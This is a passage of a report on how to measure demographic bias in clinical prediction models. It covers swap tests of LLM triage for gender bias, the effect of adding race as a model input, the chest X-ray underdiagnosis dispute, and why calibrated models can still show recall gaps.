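Emergency department nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care. Most US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Giving a patient too high a number is called undertriage. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether large language models undertriage women more than men.

The researchers wrote 9,368 short case descriptions from real emergency visits in Boston, giving each patient's age, gender, vital signs, main complaint and medications. The records contain no names, so they invented first names that fit each patient's gender and race. They then copied 9,346 of the cases, changing only the gender and the name to match, and had five models assign an urgency level to both versions. The table gives the share of pairs in which the two levels differed, split by which version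 got the less urgent level. The last column gives the share that still differed when the researchers removed name, age and gender.

| Model | Pairs that differed | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Ratio | Differed with details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
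| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every model changed its answer in more than 5% of pairs. The last column casts doubt on this. With name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so any remaining differences come from a model answering inconsistently. For Mistral and Nemotron, the answers differed at least as often without the demographic details as with them. The team measured inconsistency directly only for Gemini. They ran 499 cases twice, and two answers changed.

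The direction of the differences is better evidence, because random changes should favour men and women equally. By that test, DeepSeek clearly undertriages women (95% interval for the ratio, 1.90 to 2.44), and Gemini does so to a lesser extent (1.19 to 1.52). The intervals for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral include 1, and Nemotron slightly disfavours men.

The differences were largest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.1, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8. This matches human care, where women with heart attacks wait longer for assessment. The test changed only gender within each pair, so the results by ethnicity show gender gaps within each group. DeepSeek's ratio was highest for Hispanic patients (2.79) and lowest for Black patients (1.92). Gemini's ratio rose with age, from 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those 65 and over.

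The team changed one detail at a time to find out what DeepSeek responds to. Changing only the stated gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02, so the word "female" seems to affect DeepSeek more than the name does.

Telling a model to ignore demographics did not reliably help. DeepSeek's ratio fell only from 2.15 to 2.12, while Gemini's fell from 1.34 to 1.10. For Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the share of pairs that differed rose to more than a third. When the models were prompted to reason step by step, their levels agreed less with the nurses' in all five cases.

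The size of the bias may be different in practice, because the cases were summaries without the patient's appearance or behaviour, and the sample included a larger share of very urgent cases than a real emergency department sees. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

A French study that Young and Matthews cite found a much smaller effect. In more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital, a model gave the same case a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female.

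### Changing the stated demographics in a thousand cases

The triage audit is a swap test, in which researchers change only a patient's stated demographics. Zhang and colleagues had used the idea in 2020 by having SciBERT complete a sentence about a patient who became violent. In the model's completions, a White patient was sent to hospital and a Black patient to prison.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025) reports the largest swap test in medicine. The team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated demographics, such as race, income, housing or sexuality. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, about six from each model for every version.

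*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises findings that nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. These differences appeared in all nine models and persisted after correction for multiple testing, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

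This result for Black patients is the opposite of what the triage audit found for women. A model that sends more Black patients to urgent care might miss fewer of their emergencies but also lead to more unnecessary treatment. A swap test alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

Reviews have found similar biases in many other models, but *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) notes that studies measure bias in very different ways, including accuracy, probability scores and how often a group appears in the output. This makes it hard to combine their results into an estimate of how large the problem is.

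### Why a swap test and a recall gap can disagree

A swap test compares two versions of each patient's record, so the groups being compared can't differ in age or severity. A recall gap compares different patients, who may differ in both. Calculating it also requires labels showing who was ill, which a swap test doesn't need.

The two measures are related. If researchers have labels, they can take the records of women who have the condition, change the stated gender to male and measure recall again. The gap between women and men then splits into two parts:

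Recall gap = (recall for women − recall for women's records marked male) + (recall for women's records marked male − recall for men)

The first part is the effect of the stated gender, which a swap test measures. The second part comes from the other differences between women's and men's records, such as symptoms, test results and doctors' wording. The table applies the formula to two invented models that detect heart attacks.

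| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, men | 80% | 76% |
| Recall, women | 50% | 76% |
| Recall, women's records marked male | 50% | 82% |
| Effect of stated gender | 0 | −6 |
| Effect of other differences in the records | −30 | +6 |
| Recall gap (women minus men) | −30 | 0 |

Model 1 does not use the stated gender, so it passes the swap test. It relies on mentions of crushing chest pain, which are less common in women's notes in this example, so it misses half of the women's heart attacks. Model 2 fails the swap test because it rates a patient as less urgent when the record says "female". Its recall gap is still zero because the women's records happen to contain clearer signs of a heart attack.

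The triage audit contains a real example of this disagreement. DeepSeek put women and men in the two most urgent levels at rates 2.4 points apart, within the 5-point limit that the team had set in advance. Yet when it gave the woman and man in a pair different levels, the woman was more than twice as likely to get the less urgent one. Part of the reason is that a ratio can be large when the underlying numbers are small. The woman got the less urgent level in 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%, a difference of 4.4 points. Also, some pairs differed only between levels such as 3 and 4, which doesn't affect the rates for the two most urgent levels.

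By contrast, Nemotron changed its answer in 44% of pairs, but the changes went both ways, so the shares of women and men in the most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points. The level it assigns a patient depends heavily on chance, which a comparison of group averages would not show.

A swap test also can't detect errors that affect everyone. Nurses had put 16.8% of the cases in level 1, but Gemini put only 1.6% there. Even if all of those were correct, it found fewer than one in ten of the patients who needed resuscitation.

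Not every change in a swap test is an error. The UK diabetes model described earlier would give a different risk score if a patient's ethnicity were changed, yet Asian people gained less from the version that ignored ethnicity. In the triage audit, a lower level for a woman with chest pain might reflect bias or a real difference in risk. The team did not link these changes to patient outcomes, so the audit can't distinguish the two.

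A swap test, which changes the stated demographics, may also leave other clues in place. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which models trained on notes that never mentioned race could still identify a patient's race from other information in the text. A model could respond to those clues and still pass the test.

The test of name-removal tools avoids most of these problems because the correct answer is always to remove the name, whatever it is. A difference in recall between two sets of names is therefore both a swap effect and a recall gap. In diagnosis and triage, researchers would need to run the swap on records with known outcomes and report both parts of the formula.

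## Gaps found in models built on patient records, risk scores and medical images

A swap test changes a patient's stated race and keeps the model the same. Researchers can also train one version of a model with race and one without, then test both on the same patients. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, using 376,211 visits to the emergency department of the Boston hospital where the MIMIC data come from.

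### Adding race to a model of hospital admission

The team trained a small neural network to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient, using information known at triage, such as the main complaint, age, sex, vital signs, urgency level and arrival by ambulance. Both versions began with the same weights and processed the training data in the same order, and the team repeated the training 50 times. The table gives results for the 112,864 visits held out of training.

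| | Visits | Admitted | Recall without race | Recall with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66,200 | 43.5% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Black | 25,073 | 28.4% | 53.5% | 43.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Hispanic | 9,419 | 25.1% | 48.9% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Asian | 4,965 | 31.1% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Other | 7,207 | 30.2% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

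Recall fell by about 10 points for Black and Hispanic patients. The overall scores did not show this drop. AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, and accuracy was 76.8% in both cases.

With race as an input, the network could use each group's past admission rate. Adding race raised the predicted risk of White patients by an average of 1.9 points and lowered that of Black patients by 3.1 and Hispanic patients by 5.0. A drop of a few points doesn't affect patients whose scores are far from the threshold, but many who were just above it are no longer flagged. Of the 7,113 visits by Black patients that ended in admission, the network flagged about 3,807 without race and 3,072 with it, or 735 fewer. It also raised about 774 fewer false alarms among Black patients. These two changes nearly cancel, so accuracy hardly changed.

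Licoppe and colleagues tested whether the shift came from the small size of some groups. They repeated records until every group was as large as the White group, then retrained the network. The shift shrank but still averaged −1.5 points for Black patients and −3.0 for Hispanic patients. Shuffling the race labels before making predictions almost eliminated the shifts, so the race entry itself was causing them.

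The gap was large even without race, at 11 points for Black patients and 16 for Hispanic patients. Part of it comes from using a single threshold when one group has a lower admission rate. The paper doesn't report its decision threshold, so a hospital can't tell how large either gap would be at the threshold it uses.

Calibration was generally good in every group, with and without race in the model, so the lower recall doesn't mean that including race made the model worse at predicting admissions. But doctors decide whom to admit, and their decisions may not match what patients need. If doctors admitted too few Black patients, a model that predicts admissions accurately will repeat the mistake. Licoppe and colleagues advise developers to test the effect of race before including it in a model of this kind.

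### When adding race raises recall

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite effect. The study used the records of 4,230 people in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Its models estimated the risk of recurrence within three years. The researchers set the threshold at 5% because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

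| | Patients | Recurrence within three years | Recall without race | Recall with race | False alarm rate without race | False alarm rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 9.5% | 96.9% | 92.1% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 554 | 13.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 13.0% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 12.5% | 90.0% | 98.4% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

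White patients had the highest admission rate in Boston but the lowest recurrence rate in California. In both studies, adding race to the model moved each group's scores towards that group's rate of the outcome. This lowered recall for Black and Hispanic patients in Boston but raised it in California. So a developer can't know in advance whether adding race will help or harm a group's recall.

The California changes are uncertain because few people had a recurrence. At the rates in the table, about 76 Black patients had one, so the gain of 1.3 points amounts to one patient. The intervals for the other groups are also wide.

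Higher recall also brought more false alarms. Khor and colleagues measured net benefit as a percentage of the maximum any model could achieve. Adding race raised it for Hispanic patients (from 65.2% to 66.2%) and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (from 65.7% to 67.5%), but lowered it for White and Black patients. Giving every Hispanic patient intensive follow-up scored 67.5%, higher than any of the models scored for that group.

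The team also fitted a separate model to each group. This nearly closed the recall gap, bringing every group to between 90% and 92%. But recall fell by five points for White patients, the false alarm rate rose to 86% for Hispanic patients, and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients. Splitting the data left each model with few recurrences to train on.

### Three lung cancer models on the same scans

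Using sex as a model input can have the same effect as using race. PanCan2b, one of the lung cancer models that Gaur and colleagues tested, is a formula that British guidelines recommend for assessing nodules. It multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8 if the patient is a woman. The table compares its recall with that of the two deep learning models described earlier, with each model's threshold set to give 90% specificity overall.

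| | Women | Men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with cancer | 244 | 337 | 530 | 28 |
| PanCan2b | 47% | 33% | 38% | 36% |
| Sybil | 66% | 53% | 59% | 43% |
| Venkadesh21 | 71% | 66% | 69% | 39% |

PanCan2b found a larger share of cancers in women than in men but also raised more false alarms among women, which is consistent with a formula that raises women's scores. Sybil had the same specificity for both sexes at this threshold, so something else must explain its advantage for women.

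All three models assessed the same 5,911 scans, but the gap between Black and White participants ranged from 2 to 30 points. If Black participants' cancers were just harder to see, all three models should have had a large gap. However, 28 cancers are too few to measure any of these gaps precisely.

Gaur and colleagues then looked for medical differences that might explain the gaps. High blood pressure was more common among Black participants (54% against 33%), so they compared people who had it. In this group, Venkadesh21's recall was 19% for Black participants and 65% for White ones. They concluded that high blood pressure did not explain the gap and that the model was unfair to Black participants. However, the 19% is 3 of 16 scans, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

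Height accounted for part of Sybil's AUROC difference between the sexes. About 76% of the men were taller than 68 inches, compared with 6% of the women, and the difference was no longer significant among people of similar height. The team doesn't consider this a medical explanation, because height has no strong link to lung cancer. Sybil did worse for men even though they made up 58% of its training data. Earlier tests on other data had found no sex difference in AUROC, and a hospital could see a different gap in its own patients.

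### When a model is weaker for one group

In the Boston admissions study, the model had lower recall but higher specificity for Black patients, as would happen if the hospital had set a higher threshold for them. If a model separates ill patients from healthy ones less well in one group, both measures can be lower for that group.

In *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness*, Colegate, Palipana and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a model that predicts flare-ups, when lung function drops quickly. Cystic fibrosis clogs the lungs with thick mucus. The team tested the model using a US registry of 26,392 patients, of whom 24,490 were White and 1,172 Black.

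| Flare-up within | Recall, White | Recall, Black | Specificity, White | Specificity, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 62.7% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 60.8% |
| 6 months | 62.8% | 60.7% | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| 12 months | 62.0% | 60.8% | 65.5% | 62.2% |

The gaps are small, but all six are in the same direction. A different threshold for Black patients would improve one measure but worsen the other, and the team found that giving each group its own best threshold made little difference. Predictive performance was about the same for Hispanic patients as for others, with an AUROC of 0.668 against 0.672 for flare-ups within three months.

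The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Recall for Black patients at three months has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which would require more than 5,000 independent positives. The paper has only 1,172 Black patients, so the calculation must have treated many visits by the same person as independent.

Colegate and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. About 49% of White patients had two copies of F508del, the best-known mutation behind the disease, while 40% of Black patients had no copy or an unknown mutation. Black patients also had slightly fewer clinic visits per year (4.95 versus 5.25), which gave the model fewer measurements. They did not test whether either difference caused the gap.

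### Few cases and large gaps

Gaps are often largest in the smallest groups. Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models*, studied 1,101 emergency patients at a public hospital in Indianapolis. They compared two models for predicting who would need help with problems such as housing, food or money within 30 days, one built from a year of records and the other from patients' answers to a questionnaire.

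| | Patients | Recall, records | Specificity, records | Recall, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 347 | 70.3% | 69.7% | 67.8% |
| Black | 511 | 59.1% | 74.8% | 37.0% |
| Hispanic | 203 | 35.7% | 67.6% | 27.6% |
| Other | 40 | 18.8% | 87.5% | 6.3% |

The result for Hispanic patients is the most worrying. Recall was half that of White patients and specificity was slightly lower, so a lower threshold would not fix the problem. AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for White patients. The most important inputs also differed between groups, which may mean that the team fitted a separate model to each. If so, part of the gap could come from training the model for Hispanic patients on only 203 people.

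In the group of 40, the model found 3 of 16 positives, a recall of 18.8% with a 95% interval of 7% to 43%. Even the 16 is doubtful, because the paper's description of its patients lists only 11 positives in this group. The totals for the whole study don't match either. The overall recall, specificity and precision together imply about 573 positives, but the description lists 451. The gaps between the larger groups are probably too wide for a counting error alone to explain, but the exact figures are unreliable.

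As described earlier, the label also misses people whose needs nobody noticed, because it is based on referrals, appointments and notes about such services.

Small numbers also limit a study of the Deterioration Index, which hospitals use to spot inpatients who are getting worse. Epic sells both this index and the End-of-Life Index that Stanford audited. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) ran the Deterioration Index in eight Midwestern hospitals without showing staff the scores. In 1,436 of the 13,918 hospital stays they analysed, the patient moved to intensive care, went on a ventilator or died.

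Byrd and colleagues report each group's recall divided by that of White patients, at the threshold with the highest F1. The ratio was 0.64 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 1.21 for Black patients. Only 33 of the American Indian and Alaska Native patients' stays ended in deterioration. If recall for White patients was, for example, 30%, a ratio of 0.64 would mean the index found about 6 of those 33 instead of 10. The index ranked these patients by risk at least as well as it ranked White patients, so if the gap is real, the threshold is a likelier cause than poor ranking. Byrd and colleagues call the group comparisons exploratory.

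Datasets for suicide prediction contain even fewer positive cases. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports lower recall for Hispanic patients, and a recall of zero for Black patients in some tests. One of its test sets contained a single Black patient who had attempted suicide, so recall could only be 0% or 100%. Another contained twelve, so even if a model missed all of them, its true recall could be as high as 24%.

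*Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks*, a study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found similar rates of missed cases and false alarms for Black and White patients in two periods, as well as similar calibration. The two studies covered different patients and used different models, so their results don't contradict each other.

Gender has received less attention than race in these studies, although large gaps exist. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt published models that predict liver disease from a widely used Indian dataset. They trained four types of classifier on the original data and on data with equal numbers of men and women, repeating each experiment 100 times. The models matched the published accuracy of more than 70%, but all performed worse for women, a gap that earlier papers had not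 reported.

### The chest X-ray dispute

The best-known argument over a recall gap concerns chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections with a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The collections were CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and one from a Boston hospital.

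Each network estimated whether an image should be labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. The team defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a finding whom the network labelled "no finding". If patients with any finding count as positives, this rate is 100% minus recall.

In the Boston data, the only collection that includes race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients in more than one of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. CheXpert also had higher rates for women and younger people. In the NIH data, the rates were highest for men and people over 80, but the team points out that few patients were over 80 and that the NIH hospital admits only people with an illness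 its doctors are studying.

The groups whose illnesses were missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both rates, and that the networks were therefore selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that the experiment by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could not show selective underdiagnosis. One of their arguments is that the prevalence of the label "no finding" differs by age. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of White, Asian and Black women over 40 had this label, compared with 14% to 21% of those under 40. A network that has learned this difference will give young women higher "no finding" scores. With a single threshold, it will then label more of the ill young women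 healthy and raise fewer false alarms among the healthy ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this same pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis.

Their other main argument is that software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists missed more disease in one group, the labels would too. The team had split each collection at random into training and test data, so both would contain these mistakes. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, and radiologists record all 200 in group A but only 150 in group B.

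| | Model that finds every ill patient | Model that copies the radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found in group B | 200 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Measured recall, groups A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Measured false alarm rate, groups A and B | 0% and 6% | 0% and 0% |

If radiologists miss a quarter of the ill patients in group B and their readings are used as the labels, a model that copies them will miss the same patients but score perfectly in both groups. A model that finds every ill patient will appear to raise false alarms in group B. Testing against such labels can therefore hide unfairness in one model and wrongly suggest it in another.

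This second argument doesn't explain the 2021 results by itself. Missing labels make an accurate model look as if it overdiagnoses the neglected group, but the networks underdiagnosed underserved groups more often than other groups and overdiagnosed them less often. Differences in prevalence fit the results better. They probably explain much of the age gap, since label rates in CheXpert differ by a factor of about two between age groups, but Bernhardt and colleagues' figures help less in explaining the gap between men and women.

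Bernhardt and colleagues also raise concerns about the quality of the labels. CheXpert's automatic labels for "no finding" had an F1 of only 0.76 when researchers compared them with radiologists' labels. Errors of that size matter most for small groups, such as those defined by both race and age.

The two teams partly agree. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned that their labels might contain doctors' biases, and they expected the gaps to come from the data. Bernhardt and colleagues don't claim the networks were fair. The teams disagree about what a gap in this test proves, and the answer affects the remedy. Developers can adjust the thresholds or the weights of training patients if prevalence is the cause, but someone has to reread the images if the labels are wrong.

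Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues opposed using a separate threshold for each group. Thresholds for small groups would be very uncertain, each added trait would multiply the number of thresholds, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. Equalizing both error rates could also require deliberately worsening the results for some groups.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later tested a newer type of model, which learns from images paired with text, on the Boston X-rays. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis. Prevalence could explain this result as well, so the question remains open.

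Some X-ray models, including the enlarged-heart detector described earlier, miss fewer cases among Black patients. To separate the effect of biased labels from the effect of prevalence, researchers would need images that radiologists had reread and results for each group at several thresholds.

### Small, mixed and reversed gaps

Some models have almost no gap. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, used 415,231 admissions to the Boston hospital to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The test set contained the latest 62,285 admissions, and about 18% of those patients returned.

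| | Admissions | Cases missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 38.6% | 61.4% | 28.5% |
| Black | 11,299 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 28.6% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 39.5% | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 37.2% | 62.8% | 29.3% |
| Other or unknown | 4,119 | 40.5% | 59.5% | 28.9% |
| Men | 28,592 | 39.1% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Women | 33,693 | 38.5% | 61.5% | 29.1% |

Adisa reports that the largest difference in missed cases is 3.4 points, between Asian patients and the "Other" group. With roughly 350 readmissions among Asian patients, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The gap between men and women is 0.6 points.

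The readmission model included race as an input, as the admissions model from the same hospital did, but it showed no large gap, with similar recall, precision and AUROC across groups. This suggests that readmission rates were similar too, in which case race would add little to the predictions and a single threshold would suit every group. Still, the model missed nearly four in ten readmissions in every group, and more than seven in ten of its flags were wrong.

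*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a German study, tested a model that uses ambulance records to sort emergency patients by urgency. For the most urgent category, recall was similar for men (87%) and women (85%), but F1 was 0.41 for men and 0.26 for women. The difference came from precision, which was 27% for men and 16% for women. This precision gap would arise even with equal error rates if the most urgent cases were about half as common among women. A manual check found that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, so the recall figures are also rough.

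The same team's model for predicting death in intensive care performed significantly better for White than for Black patients, but did not differ significantly between men and women. The paper reports AUROC and AUPRC for this task rather than recall, so the size of any recall gap is unknown. AUPRC was 0.62 for White and 0.45 for Black patients, partly because of the lower prevalence of death among Black patients (9%, compared with 13% overall).

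In the ICU mortality test by Al Noman and colleagues, the "Other" ethnic group shows a gap in the opposite direction from the one for Black patients, and it is based on more deaths. In the five largest combinations of gender and insurance within the "Other" group, the network flagged 109 of the 112 patients who died (97%), compared with 227 of 304 (75%) among White patients. It also falsely flagged 28% of survivors in the "Other" group, compared with 21% of White survivors. Deaths were more common in the "Other" group (17% of stays against 10%), and a model that gives a group higher scores for that reason will find more of its deaths and raise more false alarms.

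Adding up the combinations for White patients shows that the network flagged 94 of the 132 women who died (71%) and 133 of the 172 men who died (77%). With so few deaths, chance could easily produce a six-point gap.

Al Noman and colleagues also compared methods for making the network fairer. One gave some training patients more weight than others and brought false alarm rates close to zero in every group. This method would look best on false alarms alone, but it missed the most deaths. Its typical recall across ethnic groups fell to between 15% and 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods.

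### Recall by group in each study

The table covers the studies above that report recall by group or a ratio of recalls. Their thresholds differ, so the useful comparisons are between groups in the same row.

| Study | Task | Patients, visits or scans tested | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licoppe and colleagues | Hospital admission, without race as an input | 112,864 visits | White 65%, Black 54%, Hispanic 49% |
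| Licoppe and colleagues | Hospital admission, with race as an input | 112,864 visits | White 65%, Black 43%, Hispanic 39% |
| Khor and colleagues | Cancer recurrence, without race as an input | 4,230 patients | White 97%, Black 92%, Hispanic 88% |
| Khor and colleagues | Cancer recurrence, with race as an input | 4,230 patients | White 92%, Black 93%, Hispanic 91% |
| Gaur and colleagues | Lung cancer, Venkadesh21 | 5,911 scans | White 69%, Black 39% |
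| Gaur and colleagues | Lung cancer, Sybil | 5,911 scans | Women 66%, men 53% |
| Colegate and colleagues | Cystic fibrosis flare-up within 3 months | 26,392 patients | White 63%, Black 60% |
| Mazurenko and colleagues | Need for social services | 1,101 patients | White 70%, Black 59%, Hispanic 36%, Other 19% |
| Byrd and colleagues | Deterioration in hospital | 13,918 stays | Relative to White patients: American Indian or Alaska Native 0.64, Black 1.21 |
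| Adisa | Readmission within 30 days | 62,285 admissions | White 61%, Black 61%, Hispanic 61%, Asian 63% |
| Al Noman and colleagues | Death in intensive care | 4,400 stays | White 75%, Black 80% |

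## What a gap does and does not show about a model

In most rows of the table above, the model misses a larger share of cases in one group than in another, and many readers would conclude that it is unfair. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The gap is real and not a product of chance.
2. A model that works properly has equal recall in every group.
3. The labels show who really had the condition.
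4. The cause lies in the model or its training data.
5. Fairness means equal recall.

Small test sets often leave the first premise in doubt. The other four can be false however many patients a study includes.

### Correct risks and unequal recall

Suppose a model gives every patient one of three risk scores, and the scores are exactly right in both groups.

| Risk score | Group A: patients (positives) | Group B: patients (positives) |
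|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 (30) | 600 (30) |
| 20% | 200 (40) | 350 (70) |
| 60% | 200 (120) | 50 (30) |
| Total | 1,000 (190) | 1,000 (130) |

With a threshold of 50%, the hospital flags only patients with a 60% risk. It finds 120 of the 190 positives in group A (63%) and 30 of the 130 in group B (23%). The model is perfectly calibrated and treats patients with the same risk alike, yet the recall gap is 40 points. More than half of group B's positives have a risk of 20%, too low to be flagged in either group.

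The hospital could equalise recall by flagging about 260 of the 350 patients in group B who have a 20% risk. Four in five of those flags would be false alarms, although a 50% threshold means accepting at most one false alarm per true case.

The gap can still be harmful when the predicted risks are correct, because the model may have poorer information about one group. Suppose a blood test could split group B's 350 patients into 75 with a risk of 80% and 275 with a risk below 4%. A model that used the test would also be calibrated, but it would find 69% of group B's positives. A developer should therefore find out whether better measurements exist before accepting the gap.

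### Why the best possible model usually has a gap

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out in general how the best possible model would perform when groups differ in various ways. This model gives each patient the true probability of the condition given the recorded information. The table shows what the theory guarantees if the model doesn't use the patient's group as an input.

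| How the groups differ | Example | Risks correct in each group? | Equal recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | One group is older, but people of the same age have the same risk | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Unrecorded causes | One group breathes more polluted air, which the records omit | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Prevalence | The condition is more common in one group, but ill patients look alike | Not guaranteed | Yes |
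| Presentation | The condition is equally common, but ill women have different symptoms from ill men | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Recall is guaranteed to be equal only when the groups differ in prevalence alone. Ill patients then look the same in both groups, so they get the same distribution of scores, but the model underestimates risk in the group where the condition is more common. Adding the patient's group as an input corrects the risks in all four cases, but equal recall is then not guaranteed in any of them. Real groups usually differ in several ways at once, so we should expect a gap even from a very good model.

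Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the whole population, weighted to match the group in recorded characteristics or risk scores, for example. In the example above, matching group B's scores means weighting the population to have 600 patients at 5%, 350 at 20% and 50 at 60%. Recall in this weighted population is 23%, the same as in group B, so the mix of scores explains the whole gap. If group B's recall were still lower after weighting, the same score would correspond to different risks in different groups, and the model would be miscalibrated.

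Simulation results generally matched the theory. Adding the group as an input usually improved predictions when it carried extra information, but recall often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse. The same trade-off appeared in the studies of hospital admission and cancer recurrence described earlier.

The team also used a US Census Bureau survey to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. So the explanation for a gap can change with the outcome being predicted, even within one population.

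A weighted comparison can also hide a model's poor performance. Suppose a model performs poorly for patients with both diabetes and kidney disease, and this combination is common in one group. Weighting the population to include more such patients makes the population's results equally poor, so the gap disappears even though the model still needs fixing. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this and recommend using the weighted comparison in addition to ordinary results by group. Their analysis assumes the labels are correct.

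### When the label measures the wrong thing

The US model that used health-care costs to measure health need is a clear example of a biased label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme offering extra help from nurses and more appointments. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

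At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the likely reasons for the difference include transport, work, distrust of the health system and how doctors treated them. Measuring recall against costs would not have exposed the problem, because a very ill patient with low costs would count as a negative.

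The rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, mentioned at the start of the report, comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
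|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients' share of the top 3% nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

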